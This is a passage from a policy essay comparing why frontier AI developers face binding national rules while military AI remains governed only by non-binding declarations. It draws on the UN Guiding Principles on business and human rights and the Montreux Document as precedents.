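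The main reason the outcomes differed is probably that frontier developers could be regulated without global consensus. Neither set of declarations has led to a treaty, and all the new duties for frontier developers come from individual countries, American states or the EU. If those duties had required an agreement between the United States, China and Russia, they would probably not exist.

Few parliaments have limited their own armies' use of AI, partly because such limits restrain the government itself, whereas rules for companies restrain someone else. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states remain the decisive actors in setting the agenda for non-binding AI commitments, negotiating them and carrying them out, even when companies and campaigners take part. The governments that write the military declarations therefore also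 carry them out and judge the results. Congress could provide an outside check, but so far it has mostly asked the Pentagon for information and has not set limits on its weapons.

Rivalry makes a government even less willing to restrain its own army. California's law applies to every large frontier developer doing business there, so a company's main competitors in that market face the same duties. But if the Netherlands banned a type of drone by statute, its forces would give up a weapon that Russian forces could still use. The same problem discourages treaty supporters from going ahead in the General Assembly without the countries that have the strongest armies.

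Frontier developers also face foreign rivals, and American officials worry about losing to China. But a legislature can apply its rules to foreign companies that sell in its market, while it has no comparable power over a foreign army. Rivalry can limit even a government that speaks in favour of rules. China publicly supports a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, yet Vestner and Cleobury expect it to be cautious about anything that would constrain its military advantages.

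Secrecy seems to be the weakest explanation for whether a law exists, though it makes any law harder to enforce. RSIS notes that countries have no incentive to open their military data sets to outside scrutiny. But states have agreed on binding rules for other secret weapons programmes, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 they even accepted international inspectors.

A new American law could test this ranking. If Congress passed the Senate committee's proposed limits on autonomous weapons while Russia and China remained unconstrained, rivalry and a government's reluctance to restrain its own army would look less important.

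### The Guiding Principles and the Montreux Document

The outcomes of two older non-binding texts resemble those of the two AI tracks. In 2011, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for harm to people in their operations and supply chains and act on what they find. For example, a clothing company should check whether its suppliers' factories are safe.

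Legislators later made parts of this compulsory. France passed a law in 2017 that requires its largest companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent such harm. The EU adopted a directive in 2024 for companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The laws have both since been cut back. France's Constitutional Council struck out the fines before the law took effect. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to raise the directive's thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and to drop its common rules on when victims can sue.

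The Guiding Principles were only one cause of these laws. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. The disaster put pressure on French legislators, who might have acted even without the UN text.

The same principles also gave governments an argument against a treaty. When the Human Rights Council voted in 2014 to start work on one, the United States objected that this would undermine the Guiding Principles. The talks have still not produced a treaty. A non-binding text can therefore help legislators write national laws and also help other governments resist a treaty.

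The Montreux Document of 2008 concerns private military and security companies, such as those that supply armed guards in war zones. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work, and 17 states, including the United States and China, supported the original text. It restates existing legal duties and adds good practices, such as checking a contractor's record before hiring it. More than fifty states now support it, but after eighteen years it has not led to a treaty. UN talks on binding rules for these companies began in 2010 and have not produced a treaty either.

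The Montreux Document had some effect on national law. Companies and governments used it to develop a code of conduct for private security providers, and a Swiss law that took effect in 2015 requires security companies working abroad to join that code.

The two cases suggest that non-binding texts become national statutes more easily than they become treaties, and that rules for ordinary business become binding more easily than rules connected with war. Montreux also suggests that companies are not always easier to regulate than armies. It covers companies, but governments are among their main customers and may not want strict rules for contractors they rely on in a war. The same could be true of an AI developer that sells to the Pentagon.

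The lack of binding law on military AI in 2026 is only weak evidence that none will follow, because the Political Declaration is less than four years old. France took six years to turn part of the Guiding Principles into law, and the EU took thirteen.

Two cases cannot show which of the four explanations is right. The Guiding Principles and Montreux differ in subject, the companies they cover, the public attention they received and the governments that promoted them, and any of these differences could have affected the result. Other precedents could also support a different conclusion. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights preceded binding treaties, which supports the view that declarations help, while a group of states negotiated the 1997 landmine ban without the major powers that refused to join.
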